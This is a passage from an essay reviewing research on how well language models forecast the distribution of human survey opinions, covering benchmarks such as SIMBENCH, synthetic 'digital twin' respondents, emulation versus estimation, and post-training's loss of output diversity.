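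Models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse on questions about choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs, ratings of jokes, and a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. Hu and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless makes it harder for them to represent people with unusual or disapproved views. That explanation fits conspiracy beliefs better than jokes, where taste varies for reasons a forecaster can hardly see. One exception was GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

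Models may also do well on survey questions because pollsters publish so many surveys. Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome. A system of simulated respondents called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model can get close if it has memorized roughly where the figure usually stands.

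An error of 12.8 points is large, but Pew's and Gallup's 2026 polls on the death penalty differ by 17 points, so some of the error may come from which poll was used as the standard.

### Questions that unite people and questions that divide them

Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on SIMBENCH where people mostly agreed, but worsened them where people were more divided. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when people divide evenly among all the answers. When they grouped the questions by entropy, the benefit of instruction tuning fell almost linearly as disagreement rose, with a correlation of −0.94.

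Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76/24 on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models. Pew's result on the death penalty, about 67/33 among people who took a side, has an entropy of about 0.91, which is in the range where tuning did not help on average.

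The researchers attribute the pattern to two effects of tuning. They estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow the task's instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making the forecasts less spread out. Training on human behaviour seems to avoid the second effect. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments, kept the base model's ability to match divided responses. It still scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same 70-billion-parameter model.

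Part of the pattern could appear even if base models had learned nothing about people. A forecaster that spreads its probability almost evenly will be badly wrong when 95% of people agree and nearly right when they split 50/50. A tuned model that puts most of its probability on one side will do the opposite. Even the best base model scored just 15.9, so the result is better evidence that tuned models put too much probability on one answer than that base models can predict where people divide. The researchers also got forecasts from the two kinds of model in different ways, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

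### Size, reasoning and general knowledge

Larger models generally did better on SIMBENCH. Within a family of models, each doubling of the number of parameters added roughly the same number of points. Qwen2.5, for example, scored 23.8 with 32 billion parameters and 27.6 with 72 billion. Size mattered less across families. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored less than a point above the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Instruction tuning often lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, probably because it made them more confident without making them more accurate.

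Morris and colleagues later found that using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve the simulated polls, and sometimes made them worse. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. With real people, ten times as many respondents would cut random sampling error by about two-thirds. Nearly all the error in the simulated polls must therefore have been systematic, so adding more respondents of the same kind would not remove it.

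Extra reasoning made little difference to the SIMBENCH score:

| Model | Comparison | With less reasoning | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low or high effort | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None or up to 4,000 tokens | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct or step by step | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct or step by step | 32.9 | 33.2 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step makes a model treat people as more rational than they are. People often answer surveys from a quick impression, and a model may reason its way to a different answer. The effect probably depends on the task, because Ni and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts brought chat models' predictions closer to the spread of labels people gave for hate speech and emotion.

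Across eight models, SIMBENCH scores correlated most strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro (0.94), a demanding multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many academic subjects, and on a test of graduate-level science (0.86). The correlations were weaker with following instructions (0.79), users' ratings of chat replies (0.71) and competition mathematics (0.48). The researchers conclude that simulating people depends on broad knowledge and reasoning rather than on narrow problem-solving.

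Eight models are too few to rank these abilities with confidence. The usual formula gives a range of about 0.7 to 0.99 for the true correlation behind the 0.94, and a range from below zero to almost 0.9 for the one behind the 0.48. Developers of strong models also tend to improve many abilities at once, so a high correlation does not show that knowledge of biology or law helps a model forecast opinion. A model that has retained more facts has probably also retained more poll results, which would make the correlation high even if the model had no better grasp of the people it was forecasting.

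### Forecasting Americans' views on 84 issues

Gong and colleagues looked more closely at how forecasts vary by issue, group and method. They took 84 policy questions, on subjects from health care to foreign relations, from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey of about 60,000 adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups using five levels of ideology, two categories of gender and two of race. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, forecast the distribution of each group's answers to each question, which produced 1,680 forecasts.

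The researchers compared estimation with emulation. For emulation, they had the model give a reason before choosing an answer, and repeated the same request twenty times.

They measured error with the earth mover's distance, which, unlike total variation distance, takes the order of the answers into account. It multiplies the share of people who would have to change answers by how far along the scale they would have to move, and is scaled so that moving everyone from one end to the other equals 1. On Pew's four-answer death penalty question, a prediction that wrongly moved 10% of respondents from "strongly favor" to "somewhat favor" would have an error of 0.03, while moving them to "strongly oppose" would give an error of 0.10.

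Estimation was closer than emulation to the real distribution in 77% of cases. Its average error was 0.09, compared with about 0.20 for emulation. Emulation was inaccurate mainly because the model often gave the same answer all twenty times. Estimation predicted slightly too much disagreement on average, but this error was much smaller. Where people nearly all agreed, emulation was sometimes more accurate, because giving the same answer every time was then nearly right.

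The emulation prompt is part of the problem. A conservative white man may be a farmer or a banker, religious or not, but the model received the same three facts each time it answered, so little besides the randomness in its word choice could make its answers vary. Asking for percentages avoids this problem because the model can account for differences within the group without inventing each member.

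The analysis suggests that the estimates were more accurate than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender, which Americans often argue about. The estimates of average opinion were most accurate for moderates, slightly less accurate for very liberal people, and least accurate for very conservative people. Overall accuracy varied little by gender or race, but the study divided race only into white and non-white, which could hide errors in different directions for Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans.

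Gong and colleagues could partly predict the size of these errors in advance. A statistical model that used only the wording of the question, the group and the prompt explained about half the variation in error on questions it had not been fitted to. For emulation, the same approach did worse than assuming an average error every time. A pollster could use such predictions to decide whether to put a question to a language model or to people.

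The study tested only one model, and the survey results were published seven months before its training data ended. The researchers think the training data probably didn't include the answers broken down by these groups, but it may have included summaries. Asking the model to explain its percentages slightly improved the overall match. Reminding it that real distributions can be lopsided or include answers nobody chose didn't improve the match, and made its estimates of the average opinion slightly less accurate.

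### Exaggerated differences and near-unanimous answers

Pew Research Center tested a more detailed form of emulation in September 2026 by comparing real surveys with surveys of "digital twins", synthetic respondents that a model plays using profile information. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that the digital-twin surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

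Both distortions could come from the same habit. Suppose that a model gives every simulated person the answer that is most likely for someone with that profile. Any majority in a group then becomes unanimity. Applied to Pew's July 2026 figures on the death penalty, this would produce:

| Group | Actual share in favour | Simulated share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Republican leaners | 84% | 100% |
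| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 51% | 100% |
| Democrats with a high school education or less | 60% | 100% |
| Democrats with a postgraduate degree | 36% | 0% |

The simulated figures for Democrats as a whole conflict with those for Democrats by education because each row uses a different profile. When the profile contains only party, the 33-point gap between Republicans and Democrats vanishes, because a majority of both groups is in favour. When the profile also contains education, the 24-point gap between the least and most educated Democrats grows to 100 points. A real model would be less extreme, but favouring each group's majority answer can still erase one difference and exaggerate another.

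In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) had three leading models answer questions from ten US and Canadian surveys as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models erased differences in what groups reported about access to services and other everyday experiences, and exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race. They rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A tendency to choose the most likely answer would help explain these results, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not make a model wrong about which answer is most likely.

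Ratto's most striking finding is that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. If that holds generally, anyone who knows the average can predict a group's answer more accurately by using it than by asking a model about the group.

That last condition makes the comparison harder for the models than it looks, because the average comes from the real survey and a model has to predict it. On the death penalty, using the national figure of 66% for both parties would miss Republicans by 18 points and Democrats by 15. A model that predicted 64% and 31% would miss both by 20 and lose the comparison, despite getting the gap between the parties exactly right. A test of whether models understand groups should therefore also score the predicted differences. The models also did badly on something closer to such a test, as Ratto found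 that they rarely identified which groups differ most.

A model can also predict the national total well while predicting the groups badly. If it predicted 96% support among Republicans and 41% among Democrats, the national total would still come to about 66%, because the errors cancel out. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, synthetic samples came within four points of the population's answers to frequently asked political questions, but their errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest ones. Small subgroups also have more sampling error in the human data, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

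Stable results don't show that a model predicts people well. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with synthetic ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, reports that the synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier answers, but not equally good at reproducing people's. A company that checked its simulated customers by repeating the survey would find that the answers agreed, but would learn very little about its real customers.

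### Which groups do models misjudge?

Hu and colleagues measured how much a model's score changed when it had to forecast one group instead of the whole population on the same question. They tested five of the stronger models and used questions on which groups differed unusually widely, so the loss is probably smaller on most questions:

| Characteristic that defined the group | Change in score |
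|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

It is surprising that politics is near the top, because knowing a person's party or ideology should make their opinions easier to predict. But it also gives the model more room to rely on a stereotype, and stereotypes of very religious or very conservative people may be stronger than those of 40-year-olds. We can't tell from the scores whether stereotyping is the cause.

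The errors in the US studies also vary by group. GPT-4o-mini was less accurate about conservatives than liberals, and Pew's synthetic respondents were especially inaccurate about Republicans. Ratto found larger errors for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. One likely reason is that people in some of these groups write less of the text that models learn from, and outsiders write more of the text about them. But many American writers are conservative, so post-training may matter more in their case. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal and well-educated people.

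### From groups to individuals

Forecasting one person's answer is a different problem from forecasting a group's, and a model can improve at one without improving at the other. Suppose a forecaster has to guess whether each of Pew's respondents favours the death penalty. If she knows only that 66% do, she should guess "yes" for everyone, and she will be right 66% of the time. Learning each person's party would make her forecast of the two groups much better, but it would not change her individual guesses or their accuracy, because majorities of both parties are in favour.

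*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tests which information about a person most helps a model predict their views. The researchers used Debate.org, where people voted on motions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, whether there is a god, and whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess. For each of 5,775 users, they set aside the most recent fifth of the votes and asked nine open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to predict them. They gave the models either no information about the user, a demographic profile, the user's earlier votes, or both the profile and the votes. They removed earlier votes on motions too similar to the one being predicted, since those would have revealed the answer.

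The predictions were scored with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a model identifies people who agree and people who disagree. Random guessing scores about 50%.

| Information about the user | Average of nine models | Best model (Phi-4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| Demographic profile | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| Earlier votes | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.5% |

On average, demographics and earlier votes helped about equally, and having both was only slightly better than having one. But the results differed greatly between subjects. On politics, religion and society, most of the benefit came from demographics, and earlier votes added little. On sports, entertainment, cars and travel, earlier votes helped much more. In some categories, adding a second kind of information made the predictions worse.

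Malone and colleagues take this to suggest that political and religious beliefs are more closely tied to social identity, while tastes in entertainment depend more on personal experience. Another reason is that the profiles could include a user's political and religious ideology as well as age, gender and income. Knowing that someone is an agnostic libertarian already indicates much of what they think about God and taxes. A profile limited to age, sex and education might have been a worse predictor than earlier votes for politics too.

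That would bring the results closer to those of the 2025 labelling competition, where earlier labels helped the winning team far more than demographics did. The competition's histories were also easier to use because all the earlier labels came from the same task, whereas a Debate.org user's votes might be about mythical animals and superhero films when the model has to predict that user's view on the creation of the universe.

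To use a user's past votes well, a model needs some grasp of how beliefs go together. In one example, a user had agreed that people should rely more on logic than on faith and denied that humans are God's main focus. The model correctly connected those votes to a motion that God is needed to explain the universe, and predicted that the user would disagree. This is closer to predicting a crux than to reciting a percentage, because the model has to find which earlier beliefs bear on the new one. But the small average gain suggests these models did not do this reliably, though larger models may do better.

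Giving models far more information about a person has not solved the problem either. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with digital twins of themselves on 164 outcomes in 19 studies and identified five systematic distortions. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

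### How do people compare?

A score of 40.8 would mean more if we knew what a person would score. Hu and colleagues compare models with a uniform guess, and Gong and colleagues compare two ways of asking the same model, but neither study had people forecast the same distributions. People can be far off. Students in the "Repent" sign experiment misjudged how many others would wear the sign by about 11 or 20 points, depending on whether they chose to wear it themselves. But that was only one question, and the students had no access to polls, while a language model has read a great many.

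Elections allow a comparison between models and polls of human respondents. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested synthetic survey data on 14 races. The typical (root-mean-square) error on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. An error of 8.3 points on the margin is about 4 points on each candidate's share. With only 14 races, the polls' advantage could be luck. The comparison also leaves out skilled human forecasters, who would use polls along with everything else they knew.

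Models seem to do much better at forecasting the results of experiments. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) calls language models excellent at prediction. It cites work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which they forecast the outcomes of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. Recht contrasts this with using models to measure public opinion, where researchers disagree about what a simulated answer represents. Public opinion is harder to check than an election result because the share of people who agree depends partly on how a pollster asks.

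Predicting the results of experiments does not show that a model can predict how people divide, because most experiments measure a difference between two averages. Suppose that reading an argument raises support for a policy from 50% to 55%. A model that predicts a rise from 70% to 75% gets the effect exactly right but overestimates support by 20 points both with and without the argument. Its prediction still shows that it has learned something about how people respond to arguments, which a forecast of the original split would not show.

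## Can a model describe a range of opinion that it cannot reproduce?

GPT-4o-mini did much better when Gong and colleagues asked it what percentage of a group held each view than when they asked it to answer as one respondent after another. They tested only one post-trained model, so they could not tell whether all language models have this weakness or only post-trained ones. *Emulate or Estimate?* separates the two possibilities by giving both tasks to three base models and their post-trained counterparts.

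### One survey question, asked two ways

For emulation, the researchers show a base model the start of an interview transcript in which the interviewer asks a question such as "How would you describe your household's financial situation?", and the model writes the participant's reply. If they want a Democrat's answer, they add an earlier exchange in which the participant claims to be a Democrat. They instruct a post-trained model to answer as a Democrat. Neither kind of model sees Pew's answer options.

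The researchers collect 100 replies, and a second language model matches each reply to one of Pew's four options or discards it as unusable. If 80 replies are usable and 40 of them match the second option, the emulated share for that option is 50%. The matching adds some error, since the second model agreed with a human researcher on only 74% of a sample of 200.

For estimation, the researchers give the model the question, the four options and a description of the group, and the model writes a percentage for each option. They take one set of percentages from a post-trained model and average several sets from a base model, whose replies vary more.

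The study used 59 economic questions that Pew asked in September 2019. The researchers tested the models on the general public and on six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. These are the average total variation distances from the human answers:

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
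|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

A uniform guess was off by 0.271. The base models emulated people more closely than the post-trained models did in every pair and for every group. The post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. In the smallest pair, the base model was slightly better at estimation, and both models did worse than the uniform guess.

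The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on estimation because its base version is not public. Its error was 0.142, about half that of the uniform guess. Its estimates were more accurate for very liberal people than for very conservative people. On the scale where a uniform guess scores 0, its average errors correspond to scores of about 65 and 26, respectively.

The base models were better emulators but still not good ones, beating the uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On the earth mover's distance, which penalises near misses less, they beat it in 20 of 21, so they tended to place people near the answers they gave without getting each answer's share right. Some of their error was unavoidable, because with 80 usable replies even a perfect emulator would miss by about 0.07 on a four-option question.

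At emulation, the post-trained models did far worse than a uniform guess because they kept giving much the same reply. Their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were, measured by shared word pairs, even though the researchers had increased the randomness for the post-trained models.

Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models roughly doubled them, which is consistent with Pew's finding that synthetic respondents exaggerate such differences. If two groups of people were 0.20 apart, a typical base model would put them 0.14 apart and a typical post-trained model 0.40. The base models were also better at ranking which pairs of groups differ most. But the 70% figure is probably too high, because two batches of 80 replies would differ by about 0.1 by chance even if the model ignored the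 group entirely.

### The same gap in other studies

Meister and colleagues had already found that post-trained models describe opinion better than they produce it. They asked five models for the percentage of a group that would choose each answer and, separately, for a string of thirty letters, each representing one member's answer. The string was less accurate for every model, with an error 9% larger for GPT-3.5 and 44% larger for Anthropic's Opus. Thirty letters make a coarse sample, which probably explains some of the smaller gaps. GPT-4's token probabilities were much less accurate than its percentages or its string, with an error of 0.550, compared with 0.229 for the percentages and 0.363 for a uniform guess.

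*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares describing a range of opinion with reproducing it on 100 Pew questions. GPT-4o's error was 0.22 when it stated the percentages and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. Using profiles of Pew's actual respondents did not help. When the researchers asked the same simulated person the same question fifty times, all fifty answers were identical in 57% of cases.

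A model's stated percentages and its token probabilities can even differ on which answer is most popular. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, had three open models predict groups' answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Neither method was clearly better at finding the group's most common answer. The stated percentages matched people's answers better overall because they gave the other answers a more realistic share.

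The gap also appears in simulated experiments. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used 30 experiments based on classic studies of people. The best model scored 0.847 when it judged which way an intervention would change the outcome, but 0.453 when simulated participants acted out the experiment.

In their example, an intervention raises the share of people who think cooperating benefits them from a quarter to three-quarters, and people cooperate only when they think this. Simulated participants who hold the same beliefs but always cooperate will show no effect. A model can therefore describe people's beliefs accurately, and even predict the intervention's effect, without its simulated participants behaving as people do.

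### Flattened groups and caricatures

A model emulating a group may flatten it by making its members too alike, or caricature it by making the group too different from others.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, studied both problems with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023. They compared the models' written answers with answers from members of each group and with outsiders' imitations of that group. On a question about life in American society, the models' answers as White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision were mostly closer to the imitations than to the members' answers. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

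Their explanation is that online text rarely records its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a person with impaired vision" often comes from someone writing about such people. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name often brought the answers closer to those of group members.

The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. Increasing the randomness of their output did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

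Models also caricature groups on subjects that aren't sensitive. Meister and colleagues asked how likely people were to read various books. The models' simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, while real Democrats gave those answers 12% and 33% of the time. Showing the models real distributions for five similar questions greatly reduced the error.

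Both distortions persist in recent models. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol the profiles of real survey respondents. The spread of opinion within each party was 41% of its real size, and the gap between the parties was 2.2 times as wide as the real one. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people. Two smaller open models made the same errors to a lesser degree. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a person's questions at once, which may have made each simulated person's answers more consistent.

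Different models can also distort the same group's opinions in opposite directions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict whether 340 Americans agreed that vaccines are safe. In reality, 4% disagreed and 26% were neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. None of the three models predicted that more than 5% would be neutral.

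### Why do post-trained models lose variety?

One explanation draws on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* applies this idea to opinion surveys. A post-trained model told to answer as a Democrat would be the Assistant playing a Democrat, and all the people it played would be somewhat alike. If asked for percentages, the Assistant would be answering a factual question, which is its usual job. This would explain why a model can describe a range of opinion that it cannot reproduce, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account explains.

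The simpler explanation is that post-training concentrates a model's output on fewer answers, whatever the task. Jang and colleagues found the same narrowing in tasks that did not involve imitating people. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It always answered A when told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In the Olmo 2 family, the average error on tasks like these rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 at the end. Extra training on code, without instructions to follow, did not have this effect on a Qwen model.

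Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced where the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 lost diversity on tasks such as summaries, stories and mathematics. In the version built to reason at length, training on example answers removed 62% of the variety of meaning in the base model's outputs. In the version built to follow instructions, training on example answers removed 38% and training on preferences another 23%. Versions trained only by rewarding good answers kept 93% on average.

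The first two versions went through the same kinds of training with different data, so the loss of variety seems to depend heavily on what the examples contain. It may not be inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary too much and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

Both explanations predict repetitive answers and can account for exaggerated group differences, which appear when a model always gives each group's most likely answer. The random-number result favours the simpler explanation, but not decisively, because the character choosing 42 could be the Assistant.

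A better test would compare which answers remain after post-training. If post-training only concentrates the output, a post-trained model playing a Democrat should settle on the answer that its base model most often gives for Democrats. If the Assistant is instead simulating every group, its answers for different groups should move towards the ones it gives as itself. Researchers could also check, as *Emulate or Estimate?* suggests, whether simulated members of different groups depend on the same internal representations.

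Whichever explanation is right, adding randomness is a poor remedy. Real Democrats differ from one another, but each mostly gives the same answer when asked again. Bang and colleagues found that raising the randomness, telling the model to be diverse, and adding invented life stories mostly made each simulated person less consistent. With one of the open models, answers repeated after ten days were 33% to 59% as stable as people's.

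### What does a pass on each task show?

Describing a division of opinion and speaking for each side are separate abilities. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's errors on the two tasks across their 100 questions and found a correlation of 0.008. How accurately it described opinion on a question was therefore almost no help in predicting how well its simulated people would answer that question. Similarly, a post-trained model whose simulated Republicans all agree may still be able to describe how Republicans divide.

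Characters that would each pass an ideological Turing test can still form an unrealistic population. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models play 1,144 detailed characters in a personality test. The models that followed each character's assigned traits most faithfully produced the most polarised populations, with far larger differences between high and low scorers than psychologists normally find among people.

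The abilities still seem to draw on some of the same knowledge. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording and the position of the profile in the prompt, the error of GPT-4o's simulated answers fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The same change moved two open models' combined answers closer to the percentages each model had stated.

A researcher could also avoid the problem by asking the model what percentage of people hold each view, using a random number generator to assign a view to each simulated person, and having the model write that person's answer. The simulated population would have the right variety of views only if the model's percentages were right.

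### Do the percentages show knowledge or recall?

The favourable reading is that post-trained models know how people's opinions divide and can describe this when asked directly, while the sceptical reading is that they are repeating published poll results. The 2019 Pew survey came out years before the models in *Emulate or Estimate?* were trained, so its results could have been in their training data. Remembering poll figures would help a model more with estimation than with emulation, so it could produce the gap that the studies found.

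The coin-like tasks don't help answer this question, because the model had just read the percentages it was asked to describe. The book ratings are more useful, because Meister and colleagues collected them for their study and the models could not have seen them. Being told which group to predict helped the models less with books than with Pew's questions, probably because tastes in books are harder to predict. Memorising Pew's results could also explain the difference, but the crowd workers who did the same task showed it too, and they are unlikely to have memorised Pew's tables. Across both sets of questions, the crowd workers' error was 0.250 and GPT-4's was 0.204, so GPT-4 was somewhat better than they were at guessing other people's opinions.

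Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tried to separate inference from memory. A survey in 125 countries had asked people whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and what share of others they thought would. In the average country, people underestimated that share by 29 percentage points. Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the perceived share with an average error of 7.6 points. When it also had the share who said they would give, the error fell to 5.4 points.

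The researchers then gave the models one country's data under another country's name. If the models had been recalling stored figures for the named country, their predictions should have become much less accurate, but the errors changed by less than a point. This suggests that the models had learned the general pattern that people underestimate each other's willingness, and applied it to the figures they were given. The evidence is weaker for Claude, the most accurate of the four models. Swapping high and low willingness figures between countries barely increased its error, which is odd if it was relying on those figures. A simple regression also predicted the perceived share about as well as Claude did, so the task may not require much knowledge of each country.

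A model's stated percentages can also match people's answers without reflecting either knowledge or recall. Liu and colleagues compared one model's percentages with the answers of people in 66 countries and regions, without telling it which country to predict. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so any fairly even set of percentages would have come close.

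## Can a model predict where models will disagree, itself included?

A model that answers as a group of people can get those people wrong. This problem disappears when the task is to predict the model's own answers, because they are the target and not a stand-in for people's answers. Researchers can collect as many answers from this model or others as they can pay for, using new questions with no published results that the model could have memorized. This makes models convenient for testing disagreement prediction, but they resemble each other more than people do, which makes some accurate forecasts very easy.

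### Finding the cruxes in a set of forecasts

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked whether a model can predict the points on which its own forecasts will disagree. A model that forecasts the same event several times may reach different conclusions, or the same conclusion for different reasons. The researchers look for cruxes in these differences, so a crux is a property of the whole set of forecasts, not of any single one. For example, if forecasts of whether Frontier Airlines will go bankrupt give different weight to a rival airline's recent bankruptcy, that is a crux, but an assumption about Frontier's cash that every forecast shares is not, however important it is.

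The main experiment covered 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. A model wrote three scouting reports on each team, from the viewpoints of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a specialist in match-ups. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then forecast each game nine times, once for each pairing of a report on one team with a report on the other.

GPT-5.4-nano read each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine forecasts and listed the factual questions on which the two disagreed. It included pairs that picked the same winner, because they could still disagree about why. One forecast might back a team because it rarely loses the ball, while the other expects it to lose the ball often but win through rebounding. This produced about 160 questions per game. Many were paraphrases, and grouping them left about 28 distinct cruxes in a typical game.

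To get the predictions, the researchers gave the same model all the scouting reports but none of the forecasts. In five prompts, they asked it for uncertain facts that reasonable analysts would take opposing positions on and that could change the predicted winner.

A second experiment used 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. GPT-5-nano forecast each event about 30 times, running its own web searches each time. GPT-5.4, a larger model, named the cruxes in advance from the question text alone.

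### Why the comparison needs a shuffled baseline

The researchers drew 25 cruxes from the predicted list and 25 from the extracted list. They used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match, to assess whether settling one question would necessarily settle another. They then grouped the 50 cruxes by these scores and calculated the overlap, the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists.

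The overlap is hard to interpret alone, because a group with only one crux can never contain both kinds. Suppose the 50 cruxes form ten groups of one and ten groups of four. Even if the two lists covered exactly the same ground, the overlap could not exceed 50%. The researchers therefore keep the groups as they are, shuffle the labels "predicted" and "extracted" among the 50 cruxes, and calculate the overlap again. After a shuffle, a group of c cruxes contains both kinds with probability

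1 − 2 × C(25, c) / C(50, c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The probability is 0 for a group of one, 51% for a group of two and 89% for a group of four, so the baseline in this example is about 45%.

Reber and colleagues describe the predictions as worse than a random shuffle. That baseline is roughly what two lists would score if they came from the same pool of questions, not what a model would score by guessing. A model that anticipated its cruxes well would therefore score close to the baseline, and one that named irrelevant questions would score close to zero.

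| Where the cruxes came from | Basketball: overlap | Basketball: baseline | Metaculus: overlap | Metaculus: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Extracted from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below the baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. In nine games, the predicted and extracted lists had no cruxes in common. Two random halves of the extracted list overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and extracted lists did, so the mismatch was not simply due to variety among the extracted cruxes.

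The second row of the table covers cruxes that a model extracted from one randomly chosen forecast. They came much closer to the baseline, and matched it on Metaculus. The baselines in this row are lower, partly because one forecast yields fewer cruxes. Having a model answer once therefore revealed more about where its answers would differ than asking it to predict the differences, although in basketball one forecast still missed most of the cruxes.

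### Why did the predictions miss?

The extracted cruxes were generally more specific than the predicted ones, with 91% stating a value, compared with 32% of the predictions. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while one extracted crux concerned the claim that Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers (made its opponents lose the ball 23 times) in an earlier game. When the researchers asked for more specific predictions, the model supplied them, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap below the baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell. Looser standards for a match did not close the gap either.

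The turnover example also suggests a more charitable explanation. The number of turnovers a team forced in a past game is on record, and two forecasts may differ on it only because one drew on a report that mentioned it. A model asked what reasonable analysts would dispute has little reason to name such a fact. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that some of the basketball cruxes may come from differences between the reports. They also count every crux equally, so the overlap doesn't show whether a missed question would have changed the forecast.

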